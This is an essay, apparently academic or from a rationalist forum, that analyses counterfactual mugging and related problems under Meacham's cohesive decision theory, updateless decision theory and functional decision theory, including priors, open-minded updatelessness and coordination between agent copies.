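Meacham doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, so the cohesive verdict must be derived from his formula. Suppose two comprehensive strategies differ only in whether the agent pays when it is certain of tails and Omega asks for $100. An evidential cohesive agent evaluates each strategy by conditioning its initial credences on it. If, by those credences, the coin is fair and Omega is a perfect predictor, the paying strategy is worth $4,950 and the refusing strategy $0, given that the agent plays the game. The agent's current certainty of tails doesn't affect this ranking, so it pays.

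This assumes that following a strategy includes what the agent would do in situations it never faces. Omega asks for nothing on heads, so if only actual acts counted, an agent that got heads would conform to both strategies, and conditioning on the paying strategy would not make the $10,000 more likely. Meacham's strategies cover every decision problem, which supports the broader reading, but he did not need to settle this for the cases he discusses.

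A causal cohesive agent pays only if its strategy influences Omega's prediction. In Nesov's story, Omega seems to make the prediction after the toss. If a strategy is a disposition the agent has had from the start, it influences the prediction and the agent pays. If Omega made its prediction before the agent was born, no strategy can influence it. Paying then loses $100 on tails and gains nothing on heads, so before the toss, refusing has an expected value $50 higher than paying.

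The coin doesn't have to be fair. If the agent's prior probability of heads is h, paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive whenever h is greater than 100/10,100, or about 1%. An agent with a lower prior probability of heads would refuse under either theory, so the verdict depends on which prior the theory uses.

Both theories use the agent's uncertainty from before it received its evidence, so it makes no difference that the coin was deterministic and could never have landed heads. For the same reason, a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't worked out can replace the coin.

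MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent must make two changes to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act. It must evaluate its decision rule instead of its present act, and it must stop conditioning on what it has observed. Counterfactual mugging shows why the first change isn't enough. If an agent evaluates the rule "pay when asked" but still conditions on the coin having landed tails, the rule costs $100 and earns nothing.

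### Who gets the money

The agent that pays knows that it will never receive the $10,000. The only one who gains is the agent it would have been if the coin had landed heads, and it knows that this agent doesn't exist.

Demski calls this the difference between all-upside and mixed-upside updatelessness. In all-upside cases, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent that follows the earlier plan does better in the situation it is in. In mixed-upside cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in.

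A rescued traveller loses $1,000 by paying, just as an agent who gets tails loses $100 by paying Omega. The cases differ because the traveller's plan affects whether she gets to town, while the agent's plan doesn't affect the coin toss. If the driver is right 99% of the time, the driver rescues 990 of every 1,000 travellers who would pay and only 10 of every 1,000 who would refuse. Of 1,000 agents who would pay Omega and 1,000 who would refuse, about 500 in each group get tails, and each of those 500 payers ends up $100 poorer than the refusers who got tails.

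The stingy predictor produces a similar result when it makes a mistake. An agent that takes only the empty box and leaves $1,000 behind gets nothing, though the same plan would have earned it $1 million if the predictor had been right.

It is therefore consistent to pay the driver and refuse Omega. Demski points out that one can construct decision theories that secure the all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones, and he suspects that an agent may need a separate mechanism for each. All-upside gains are fairly objective, while the claim that paying Omega is better depends entirely on the prior. Neither cohesive decision theory nor UDT makes this separation. Both add up value over all the possibilities, including those the agent has since ruled out. (An agent with indexical preferences, which favour the self it turns out to be, would object to that sum.)

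In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they consider equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

Suppose Alice has a low card. If she shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has a high card. That plan costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says the probability that it is high is 0.5, and she always loses 25 cents. So when Alice hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents because the same plan would have reduced her loss if her card had been high.

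The game makes the behaviour look much less strange, since someone who wants to keep secrets must sometimes refuse to answer even when she has nothing to hide. The best policy is also less sensitive to the prior. If Alice and Bob both start with probability h that the card is high, Alice loses h² on average if she always hides it and h if she shows only low cards. Always hiding is therefore better for any h between 0 and 1, so there is no threshold like the 1% in Omega's game.

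Demski and Garrabrant stipulate that Alice plays only once. But most people who keep secrets expect more questions, which may be why hiding the card seems sensible. The same doubt applies to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument, reported in LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of their environment and often made such offers. If paying today improves their chances in the next round, they have an ordinary reason to pay.

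A commenter on Nesov's post tried a more realistic version. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two tickets, one of which is worth $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Should you pay him back? Several people thought so, since the ticket's expected value was $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that you want to keep Bob's friendship and have him do such things again. It also isn't clear that Bob would have kept a winning ticket from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Removing these differences leaves Omega's offer, where the intuition in favour of paying is much weaker.

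### The argument for paying

The argument for paying has three disputable premises: paying was the best plan before the toss, nothing relevant has changed since then except the agent's information, and a rational agent keeps to the best plan.

*Paying was the best plan.* The table supports this, but only for an agent that had already considered Omega's game. Demski and Garrabrant describe UDT as telling an agent to do "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do", and they warn that this makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Real agents think of new possibilities over time. Nesov's agent had never heard of the game, so its earlier self may have had no opinion about it. Meacham can avoid this difficulty by using an ur-prior, but then the plan was best by a standard the agent may never have held.

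Even an agent that had thought of Omega might have thought of other predictors. One commenter invented "No-mega", which never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and play Omega's game otherwise. A plan to pay Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average, and a plan to refuse is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is more than about 33%.

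Some readers answered that Omega is now standing in front of the agent, while No-mega is pure speculation. As another commenter noticed, someone who evaluates plans without updating can't give this answer. A better reply is that the agent has equal reason to expect a predictor that rewards payers in the same way, so the two cancel out. Paying is then the best plan again, but only because the prior happens to be balanced.

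A defender can say that nothing relevant has changed except the agent's information, and that the plan already contained an instruction for tails, so learning that the coin landed tails is no reason to revise it. The critic replies that this information matters more than anything else, because it tells the agent that the gain will not come. Repeating that paying is worth $4,950 would be circular, because that figure includes the heads outcome, and the dispute is over whether that outcome should still count. Using the critic's figure of −$100 would also be circular, because it leaves that outcome out.

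Defenders have tried to break this deadlock with a symmetrical version, sometimes called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses gets nothing. An agent that ignores what it would have done had the coin landed the other way is therefore certain to do worse, whatever the prior.

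This is a good objection to ignoring the other side completely, but it doesn't show that the agent should pay in Nesov's case. In the symmetrical version, the $10,000 goes to the agent that actually exists. An ordinary evidential agent that sees heads can treat its payment as a sign that it would also have paid on tails, and so that Omega will reward it. It can pay for that selfish reason and still refuse when the money would only have gone to someone else.

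*A rational agent keeps to the best plan.* Critics object most strongly to this claim, because the agent never adopted the plan. Someone who signed Nesov's contract has a reason to pay, but it is hard to see why the contract should bind someone who only would have signed it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed to one box finds that its choice was predictable all along and that the box is full. But an agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging finds that it was never committed to paying, and it keeps its $100.

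One of Nesov's commenters defended the premise by saying that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a certain situation, you had better do it when the situation arises. Another replied that by then the equal chances that made being that sort of person desirable are gone. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, because you can want to have been a payer before the toss without wanting to be one after it.

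Meacham defends his theory by the intuitive appeal of its verdicts, so it needs no earlier commitment. That defence works well for Satan's Apple but helps little here, since even Nesov says that handing over the money seems absurd from the agent's position.

Meacham's second standard is more favorable to paying. He says the "why ain'cha rich?" argument has force against a theory when its followers can expect beforehand to end up richer by choosing one way, but choose the other way when the time comes. Ordinary evidential and causal agents do this with Omega. They know before the toss that payers average $4,950 and refusers average nothing, but they refuse on tails.

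The premise is easier to accept for someone designing an agent. A comment below *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that an AI should do what its creator would have wanted when writing the code. She doesn't yet know how the coin will land, so she would want the AI to pay. She can commit the AI in advance, whereas a person who meets Omega without warning had no chance to commit.

### Cooperating with one's past self

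Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, generalises the defence of taking the bomb that relies on an advance commitment. Decision theory would determine which choice is rational, and "commitment theory" would cover how an agent should bind its future self to choose otherwise. His "great commitment" is to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it pays Omega out of loyalty to her past self, even though she considers the payment irrational.

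This partly answers the objection that a commitment never made doesn't bind the agent. Nesov's agent couldn't have committed to this particular game, but it could have made a general commitment that covered games it had never heard of. Schmied considers this important when the coin is deterministic. He argues that a theory can evaluate a person's dispositions instead of her acts and still fail, because once she updates on tails, it gives no weight to a result that could never have happened.

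He also calls the great commitment tautologically good, but that is true only for future cases. Suppose someone first hears of the idea after Omega has asked her for $100. Including this toss in her commitment costs her $100 more than covering only later ones, and she gains nothing extra. She has no reason to include it unless she already accepts that she should act on commitments she never made.

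It is also hard to describe the payment as cooperation between the agent and their past self, because in ordinary cooperation each side benefits. The past self would have approved of paying because it didn't know how the coin would land. If it had known, it would have wanted to keep the money, and it gains nothing now from the agent's payment.

Schmied regards cohesive decision theory as the closest academic relative of these ideas, with the same recommendations apart from the question of how to suppose a plan. His complaint is that Meacham calls the acts themselves rational, which makes the theory harder to believe. (He doesn't think his own framing ultimately works either, and offers it mainly as a way to get the two camps talking.)

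In the forum discussion of Schmied's post, Dai objected to the concession. He would rather find an account of rationality on which an agent should always do what is rational, and he didn't want to say that we should force our future selves to be irrational until someone had ruled out such an account. Schmied suggested saying instead that rationality has two sides, one concerned with choices and one with commitments. Dai worried that a compromise adopted to persuade people would leave the concept of rationality more confused in the long run. If he is right to hold out for a single account, UDT, like cohesive decision theory, still has to explain why paying Omega is rational for someone who never agreed to the game.

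## Which prior judges the plan

Under both cohesive and updateless decision theory, an agent whose prior probability of heads is below about 1% refuses to pay Omega. The verdict on counterfactual mugging, as on many other cases, therefore depends on where the prior comes from. If the prior already includes what a predictor did, the prediction can't make any plan look better. But an agent whose prior includes almost no information has to allow for every imaginable predictor.

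### Three readings of "initial credences"

Meacham mentions three possible interpretations of the initial credences in his formulas. The simplest is that they are the first credences the agent ever had. He finds this uncomfortable because using an agent's first credences seems as arbitrary as using its last. In his 2016 article on belief, *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, he notes that some conceivable agents, such as one that has always existed, have no first credences.

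He prefers the ur-prior, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. The remaining option, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Cohesive theory would then resemble "ideal observer" theories in ethics, which hold that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. An agent using the first formula could also adopt the ideal subject's initial utilities.

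An agent may never have held its ur-prior. A robot, for example, may already have facts in its memory when someone first switches it on. An ur-prior matters because of its role in belief. On the rule that Meacham examines, a person's credences at any time should equal her ur-prior conditioned on the evidence she has at that time. The standard rule instead conditions her previous credences on her new evidence. The two rules can give different results if she forgets something. Suppose she learns that a fair coin landed heads and later loses the memory. Under the standard rule she must stay certain of heads, while under the ur-prior rule her credence in heads returns to 0.5.

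Meacham considers several accounts of what this function is. On one, it is any function that yields the person's actual credences at each time when conditioned on her evidence at that time. On another, it represents her evidential standards, roughly what she finds plausible apart from any evidence. He finds the second most promising, provided her standards must also be rational.

The first account is not enough for cohesive theory. Suppose Omega uses a coin about which the agent has only ever known that it landed tails. One possible ur-prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001. Conditioning either on tails gives certainty of tails, so both can fit everything the agent has ever believed. But paying Omega is worth $4,950 by the first ur-prior, and 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −$89.90 by the second. A rule for belief uses the ur-prior only after conditioning on evidence.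 Cohesive theory uses it before, so it needs information about the ur-prior that the agent's beliefs cannot supply. (If the agent knows that the coin is fair, David Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties credences to known chances, gives heads 0.5. Most facts come with no such chance.)

Bayesians also disagree about how many ur-priors are rational. Objective Bayesians hold that all agents have the same one, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ. In Meacham's example, two scientific theories fit the evidence equally well, but one is simpler and the other unifies more phenomena. A subjective Bayesian can say that reasonable people may weigh these virtues differently and so favour different theories. In cohesive theory, two agents with the same evidence, utilities and options could then both be right when one pays Omega and the other refuses. An objective Bayesian avoids this result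 but has to say what the one rational ur-prior is, and Meacham points out that asserting that it exists doesn't identify it.

### Weights as belief and as concern

In the simpler form of UDT, Dai's algorithm has a probability for each program the agent cares about. The designer writes these probabilities into the code as part of the agent's preferences, so it isn't obvious that they express beliefs.

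In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai discussed what such weights could mean. If they express how likely the agent is to be in each world, it has no reason to favour one world over another before observing anything, yet the weights can't all be equal. They might instead express how real each world is, but then the agent would need to know how reality came to be distributed among the worlds. Or all possible worlds might be real, with the weights expressing how much the agent cares about each. This seems arbitrary too, though people usually accept more arbitrariness in values than in beliefs.

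We can't tell from an agent's choices which interpretation is correct, because expected utility depends only on weight multiplied by utility. Suppose one agent gives heads and tails equal weight and values a dollar the same in both. Another gives heads a weight of 0.1 and tails 0.9, but values a dollar nine times as much in heads as in tails. For the second agent, paying Omega is worth 0.1 × 9 × 10,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 8,910. That is 1.8 times the first agent's 4,950, and the same factor applies to any other sums Omega offers, so the two agents always make the same choice.

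Meacham distinguishes belief from concern. An ur-prior is a standard for belief, so an agent can be irrational for having the wrong one. If the weights in UDT express concern, a designer who doesn't care about the heads program can give it no weight without making a mistake, and her AI is right to keep its $100. This makes paying Omega much less puzzling, since an agent pays only if it cares what happens on heads, but it also means that a rational agent need not pay.

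### A fact the agent starts with

The readings of "initial credences" lead to different verdicts in Meacham's variant of Newcomb's problem, where the agent's first credences already reflect what is in the boxes. Suppose a robot wakes up certain that the opaque box is empty. It knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, but nobody has told it which choice the predictor forecast.

On the first-credence reading, the robot expects $0 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so it takes both. On the ur-prior reading, the fact about the box is evidence the robot had from the start. Under its ur-prior, the contents can still be uncertain and the robot's strategy can be evidence about them. If so, the evidential version of cohesive decision theory recommends taking one box. The ideal-subject reading is ambiguous here, because Meacham doesn't say whether an ideal subject "in the agent's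 situation" would start with the same memory.

UDT's recommendation depends on where the designer puts the fact that the box is empty. If it is in the input string with the robot's other memories, the robot still compares policies across programs in which the box is full and ones in which it is empty. If the designer instead lists only programs that leave the box empty whatever the robot does, no policy can fill it.

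| What judges the plan | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credences, certain the box is empty | $0 | $1,000 | Both |
| Ur-prior that leaves the contents open | $990,000 | $11,000 | One |
| Ideal subject with the robot's memory | $0 | $1,000 | Both |
| Ideal subject without that memory | $990,000 | $11,000 | One |
| UDT, fact in the input string | $990,000 | $11,000 | One |
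| UDT, fact in every listed program | $0 | $1,000 | Both |

UDT therefore ignores what an agent learns through its input but still uses what its designer knew when writing the list. That knowledge favors two-boxing only if the designer was almost certain that the box would be empty. Suppose programs with a working predictor get a share w of the total weight, and programs in which the box is always empty get the rest. One-boxing gains $979,000 in the first group and loses $1,000 in the second, so it is better when w is above about 0.1%.

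Meacham doesn't think a two-boxer of this kind revives the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, because it doesn't pass up a gain it foresaw. If someone objects that it does badly by the objective chances, he replies that either it doesn't know those chances and is poor because of that ignorance, or it knows them and its credences don't match them. But in the second case its initial credences are faulty, which is a good reason not to judge a whole life's plans by them.

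According to the forum post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, updateless decision theorists disagree about how early the standpoint should be. Some would place it before the agent existed, because others may have studied the agent's code when deciding whether to create it. At that point, the agent knows only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason. A more moderate view places the standpoint shortly after the agent's creation, when the agent knows at least some basic facts.

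### How current beliefs come back in

Under Meacham's second formula, the agent's current beliefs about its starting credences affect which plan is best, and so can determine whether the agent pays Omega.

Suppose an agent can't remember whether its original probability for heads was 0.5 or 0.001. If it is 10% confident that the probability was 0.5, paying is worth 0.1 × 4,950 − 0.9 × 89.90, or about $414, so it pays. If it then reads old design notes that lower its confidence to 1%, paying is worth about −$40, so it refuses.

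The notes contained no information about the coin or Omega. The agent now takes evidence about its own past into account, but it still ignores that the coin landed tails.

The formula works the same way if the agent is uncertain which ur-prior is correct. A convincing argument about how to weigh simplicity against unification could then change the agent's plan, even if the agent learned nothing new about the world.

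### Credences the agent no longer holds

Meacham's critics ask why an agent should base its choices on its initial credences instead of its current ones. He replies that the question either assumes standard decision theory or does not arise, since a cohesive strategy already takes current credences as an input.

The complaint has a further answer on the ur-prior reading. An agent whose current credences are its ur-prior conditioned on its evidence hasn't abandoned that prior, since it still relies on it whenever it interprets evidence. The complaint has more force against the first-credence reading, because an agent may have started with credences it now considers foolish. The complaint also applies to someone whose evidential standards have changed, if the theory makes her follow her old ones.

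Defenders of UDT appeal to consistency over time. Before the toss, an agent that would refuse to pay Omega after seeing tails would pay up to $4,950 for a device that stopped it from refusing, while an updateless agent needs no such device. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* treats this as an extension of the usual case for Bayesianism, which already requires an agent's beliefs to be consistent with each other and with its earlier beliefs.

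Consistency is a good reason to keep to a plan from now on, but a weaker reason to adopt an old prior. An agent could use everything it knows today to choose the best plan, then stick to it. It would pay Omega if a later coin toss landed tails, but not for a coin that had already landed tails when it chose the plan. According to the post, which favours a similar approach, such an agent should do well in any Newcomb-like problem it foresees. The post also acknowledges that an agent free to rewrite itself may settle its plans soon after its creation, when it knows almost nothing, and so have the same trouble as UDT.

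### Predictors who reward the opposite

An updateless agent may never recover from a bad prior. Ordinary Bayesian agents with quite different priors can usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. An updateless agent can also learn in simple cases, such as Dai's urn. But if its prior includes predictors who reward it for what it would do in other situations, its plan still takes them into account even after it gets evidence that it will never meet them.

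*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards like agents that update, so they reward anyone whose policy is to refuse offers such as Omega's, much like No-mega does. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100. Its policy for Earth determines what the lizards would have given it, so it refuses if their reward is worth more than $4,950. It gives the same answer every time, even after decades on Earth with no sign of a lizard civilisation.

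Even if the prior probability of Lizard World is one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion is enough to outweigh Omega's offer. Agents that have to learn about an unfamiliar world usually need a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds. Anyone who says that UDT pays Omega is therefore assuming that nothing else in the agent's prior outweighs the offer. Demski thinks this is a large assumption. It is just as large for cohesive theory on the ur-prior reading, since credences based on no evidence can hardly rule out Lizard World.

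This counts against using the earliest possible prior, while the case of the robot that wakes up knowing the box is empty counts against using one that is too recent. An agent whose prior contains almost no information can benefit from very old predictions, but it also has to satisfy predictors that exist only in its prior.

Demski also describes a case without lizards in which the agent seems to go wrong. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100 every week because of that toss. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have received $10,000 every week. Judged by the prior, each payment is as good as the first, so the agent keeps paying forever. Demski expects that many people who would gladly pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week, after handing over $10,000.

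One remedy is for the agent to update on each fact eventually, say a year after learning it. It then pays Omega for a year and stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because it hasn't yet updated on the latest toss. Once it has known for a year that it lives on Earth, it stops trying to please the lizards.

The delay makes the agent less consistent. At the start, the agent would prefer to have no delay, since paying every week is the best plan by its prior. A critic could also say that an updateless agent departs from what looks best on Earth only when it has a good reason, and the delay makes it ignore that reason. Demski replies that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior itself is good. He also notes that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would never want to rewrite itself. An agent with a broad prior might do so out of ignorance.

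Demski considers changing the prior instead, so that distant possibilities have less influence on each other. One idea is to have the hypotheses in the prior bargain over the policy, which might stop a greedy hypothesis like Lizard World from determining it. But if the world does contain such links between distant possibilities, an agent that rules them out in advance is deluding itself. Demski doesn't claim to have solved this or insist that agents must eventually update on everything.

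### Open-minded updatelessness

A prior can also be bad because it leaves out relevant possibilities that the agent hasn't thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss such agents in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments to gain an advantage over others before thinking of something important.

A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan when it becomes aware of a new possibility. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best plan still available, judged by that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent still doesn't condition on what it has observed.

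Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent is a predictor that predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If she plans to dare whatever the predictor does, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she plans to swerve when it dares, it dares and she gets −1. If they crash, she gets −10. Some predictors may be "crazy" and dare whatever Alice plans.

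If p is her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring is worth −10p, and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1. She should plan to swerve if p is more than 10%. But at first she has never thought of crazy predictors, so she plans to dare. Then the predictor dares, which she had believed impossible, and she thinks for the first time that the predictor may be crazy.

If Alice is closed-minded, she dares and crashes. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability she should have assigned to a crazy predictor before the game began. If that probability is 50%, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If it is 5%, daring is worth −0.5 and she still dares, even though she can see the other car coming at her. An agent that updated on the approaching car would swerve in both cases.

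Open-mindedness can also leave Alice worse off. A normal predictor may realise that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. It therefore dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded Alice would have got. Macé and colleagues consider a version of the theory in which she refuses to change her plan whenever someone could exploit the change in this way. They prefer the version in which she can be exploited, because an agent that has accepted a new prior should want the plan that is best according to that prior.

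One of the three has linked open-mindedness to Meacham's ideal-subject reading. The ur-prior could be the prior that the agent would or should have had if it had been more aware, so it would change as the agent thought of new possibilities. Meacham's second formula fits this better than his first. Suppose an ideal subject would have given crazy predictors a 50% chance. Under the first formula, swerving was always the right plan, even when Alice had no way of knowing it. Under the second, her plan depends on her current estimate of the ideal subject's credences, which changes when she thinks of crazy predictors.

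Meacham's own work on ur-priors allows two descriptions of such a change. Suppose someone gives theory T a credence of 0.4 and theory U a credence of 0.6, and then hears of a plausible rival, V. Ordinary conditioning can never raise her credence in V above zero, because she was certain that either T or U was true. Meacham suggests that she may have been wrong to leave V out and is now correcting the error. Alternatively, her evidential standards may have changed, in which case she needn't have been irrational before.

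New awareness doesn't help with Lizard World, because the agent has already thought of the lizards. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses the term more broadly, for theories that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. For example, an agent might rethink its principles for choosing a prior and conclude that it had given the lizards too much weight.

Demski supports this wider version with another thought experiment. Suppose the designers of an updateless AI know exactly what humans value but have only narrowed the human prior down to two candidates. If the AI gives each candidate equal weight forever, the wrong one might lead it into disaster. The designers would want it to find out which candidate is right and change its plans accordingly. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors, because they are still working out which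 one to endorse. Meacham's second formula already allows this, since the agent's current credences determine how much weight each candidate gets.

It is hard to stop such an agent from updating on everything else as well. Alice thinks of crazy predictors only because she has just seen a car dare, and seeing it may influence how likely she thinks they were beforehand. Similarly, an agent that has just lost Omega's coin toss might decide that it should never have given heads an even chance, and so keep its $100.

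## Whose choices and whose outcomes the plan covers

To rank plans by a prior, we must know whose behaviour each plan fixes. Meacham describes cohesive decision theory as a way for an agent to coordinate its own acts at different times, so a comprehensive strategy fixes the acts of one agent. An updateless policy fixes an algorithm's output wherever the algorithm runs, including in copies of the agent and in a predictor's simulation. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a short forum post, summarises this as "You're all your copies at once." The difference matters most when several agents have to act together.

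### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai's coordination game, which led him to revise his theory, is the simplest example. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. The copies run the same code and want to maximize their total winnings.

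UDT1, which chooses an output only for the input it has received, can fail here. To compare A with B, copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 would do in each case. If its mathematical intuition treats the two outputs as always the same, A and B both lead to nothing. If it treats them as always opposite, A and B both lead to a total of $20, and an algorithm that breaks ties alphabetically returns A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing. Tossing a coin would do better, but would earn each copy only $5 on average.

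UDT1.1 compares whole policies, of which there are four.

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Each gets if both follow the policy | Expected if the other's choice is an independent 50% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 | $5 |
| B | B | $0 | $5 |
| A | B | $10 | $5 |
| B | A | $10 | $5 |

Two policies tie for best, but the tie is now harmless because both copies break it in the same way. For example, both might choose the policy of A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. Each then looks up its own number to see which action to take.

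This works because the agents share a tie-breaking rule. Two agents with different code could agree on which two policies are best and still pick different ones. If agent 1 follows "A for 1, B for 2" and agent 2 follows "B for 1, A for 2", both choose A.

### Can a better intuition rescue UDT1?

A defender of UDT1 can blame the mathematical intuition. McAllister's formal statement of UDT1 allows an intuition that assigns probability 1 to copy 2 returning B whatever copy 1 does, and to copy 1 returning A whatever copy 2 does. Copy 1 then expects $20 in total from A and nothing from B, while copy 2 expects $20 in total from B and nothing from A, so they choose differently and win.

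The obvious objection is that this is cheating, because someone who already knew the answer wrote it into the intuition and could have used the same method to make the worst output look best.

The defender can answer by setting three general conditions on an intuition, none of which refers to which choices win. The intuition should leave no uncertainty about what would follow from each output, be right about what the agent actually wins, and be right about what would happen if someone altered the output of one copy and left the other alone. Only two intuitions satisfy all three conditions in this game, and with either one the copies choose differently.

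That reply is better than it first appears, but it leaves the designer to choose between the two surviving intuitions, a tie that UDT1.1 breaks itself. The demand for certainty is also hard to justify, since nothing in the description of the game favours copy 1 choosing A over B. Dai argued only that reasoning about the logical dependence between the copies' outputs isn't enough to find the right choice, and he never denied that an agent could make it.

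### The same game for a cohesive agent

Ordinary cohesive theory ranks whole strategies, so it doesn't have UDT1's problem. But we can't infer anything about one agent from supposing that the other follows a strategy unless the initial credences connect them. An evidential cohesive agent that is certain from the start that the copies follow the same strategy gets the third column of the table, and chooses one of the two winning strategies.

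A causal cohesive agent can reach the same result if its strategy is a disposition it had before Omega copied it, because the copy then has the same disposition. If someone built the other agent independently, supposing that the first agent has a different strategy doesn't change what the other agent does. If the first agent then assigns a 50% probability to each of the other's choices, the last column applies. All four strategies in that column are worth $5, so the theory permits all of them.

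### A strategy for every possible agent

Meacham suggests an extension that would coordinate different agents. A global comprehensive strategy pairs every possible agent with a comprehensive strategy. Its value is:

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) × u(wⱼ)

Here each oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, which all agents share, and cr(oupᵢ) is the credence that this candidate is correct. To evaluate a global strategy, one calculates its expected utility under each candidate, supposing that all agents follow their assigned strategies, and then averages the results over the candidates. An agent should perform the act that the best global strategy assigns to it. Meacham uses an objective ur-prior to avoid deciding whose prior to use to evaluate everyone's behaviour.

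In Dai's game, a global strategy can assign A to one agent and B to the other even if they have nothing in common. They don't need to share code or believe they are alike, because supposing the global strategy already includes supposing both agents' choices. It makes little difference here whether one supposes the strategy by conditioning or by imaging.

However, Meacham does not say whose utilities the u in this formula stands for. In his second formula for ordinary cohesive theory, u is the acting agent's current utility function. If it means the same here, the global theory does badly in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player's favourite global strategy is the one where it defects and the other player cooperates, which would earn the defector $1,001,000. If both players carry out their own parts of their favourite strategies, both defect and get $1,000 each. The same happens to twins who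 choose alike 99% of the time, although an ordinary evidential cohesive agent would cooperate with such a twin.

Dai posed a harder coordination game that leads to a similar failure. The players again score only if they choose differently from each other, but now whoever chooses D gets 5 and whoever chooses C gets 4. Each player favours the global strategy in which it chooses D, so both choose D and get nothing.

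Adding up everyone's utilities would produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, since two cooperators get $2,000,000 between them, while a cooperator and a defector get only $1,001,000. But this needs a common scale for different agents' utilities, and Meacham doesn't provide one. In another footnote, he allows that utilities may measure value by a standard other than the agent's own interests. If all agents shared a moral standard, a u not indexed to any agent would make sense, and the global theory would resemble rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general adoption would have the best results.

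Even when the agents share u, global strategies can tie for best. In Dai's harder game, both ways for the two agents to choose differently from each other give a total of 9, and in his original game both give $20. Meacham's rule permits an agent to follow any of the best global strategies, so the two agents may follow different ones and end up making the same choice.

The global theory also assumes a great deal of cooperation. Ordinary cohesive theory recommends that Meacham's alcoholic go to the bar, assuming that she will stay sober, and the global version likewise assumes that everyone will follow the global strategy. An agent who is sure that the others won't comply gets very little guidance from the ranking, because that situation hardly ever arises if everyone follows the strategy.

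| | Ordinary cohesive theory | UDT1.1 | Global cohesive theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose choices the plan fixes | One agent's, at all times | Those of every run of one algorithm | Those of every possible agent |
| How other agents' choices enter | Through the initial credences | Through the mathematical intuition | As part of the plan |
| Whose utilities score the plan | The agent's, initial or current | Those in the algorithm's code | Not specified |

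A global strategy can also treat two copies differently when they have received the same input. Suppose Omega doesn't number the copies. Without a coin or other source of randomness, any UDT algorithm returns the same output in both and wins nothing. A global strategy can assign A to one copy and B to the other, but neither copy can tell which assignment is its own. This matters less to Meacham than it would to Dai, because Meacham leaves open how agents work out what to do.

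### When a theory would not choose itself

Functional decision theory faces a version of Dai's problem. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use and that causal decision theory does not. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a forum post, applies this test to their theory.

The post uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a deterministic agent plays against its clone. One learns that it is the guard, and the other learns that it is the inmate. The payoffs below list the inmate's first.

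| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The main formula in *Functional Decision Theory* has an agent intervene on the output of its decision function for its own observations. The guard therefore varies the output for "guard" and holds the output for "inmate" fixed. Defecting gains the guard 2 if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects, so the guard defects. The inmate reasons the same way and also defects, and the two end up with −1 and 0. If both had followed the policy "cooperate in either role", they would have got 3 and 4.

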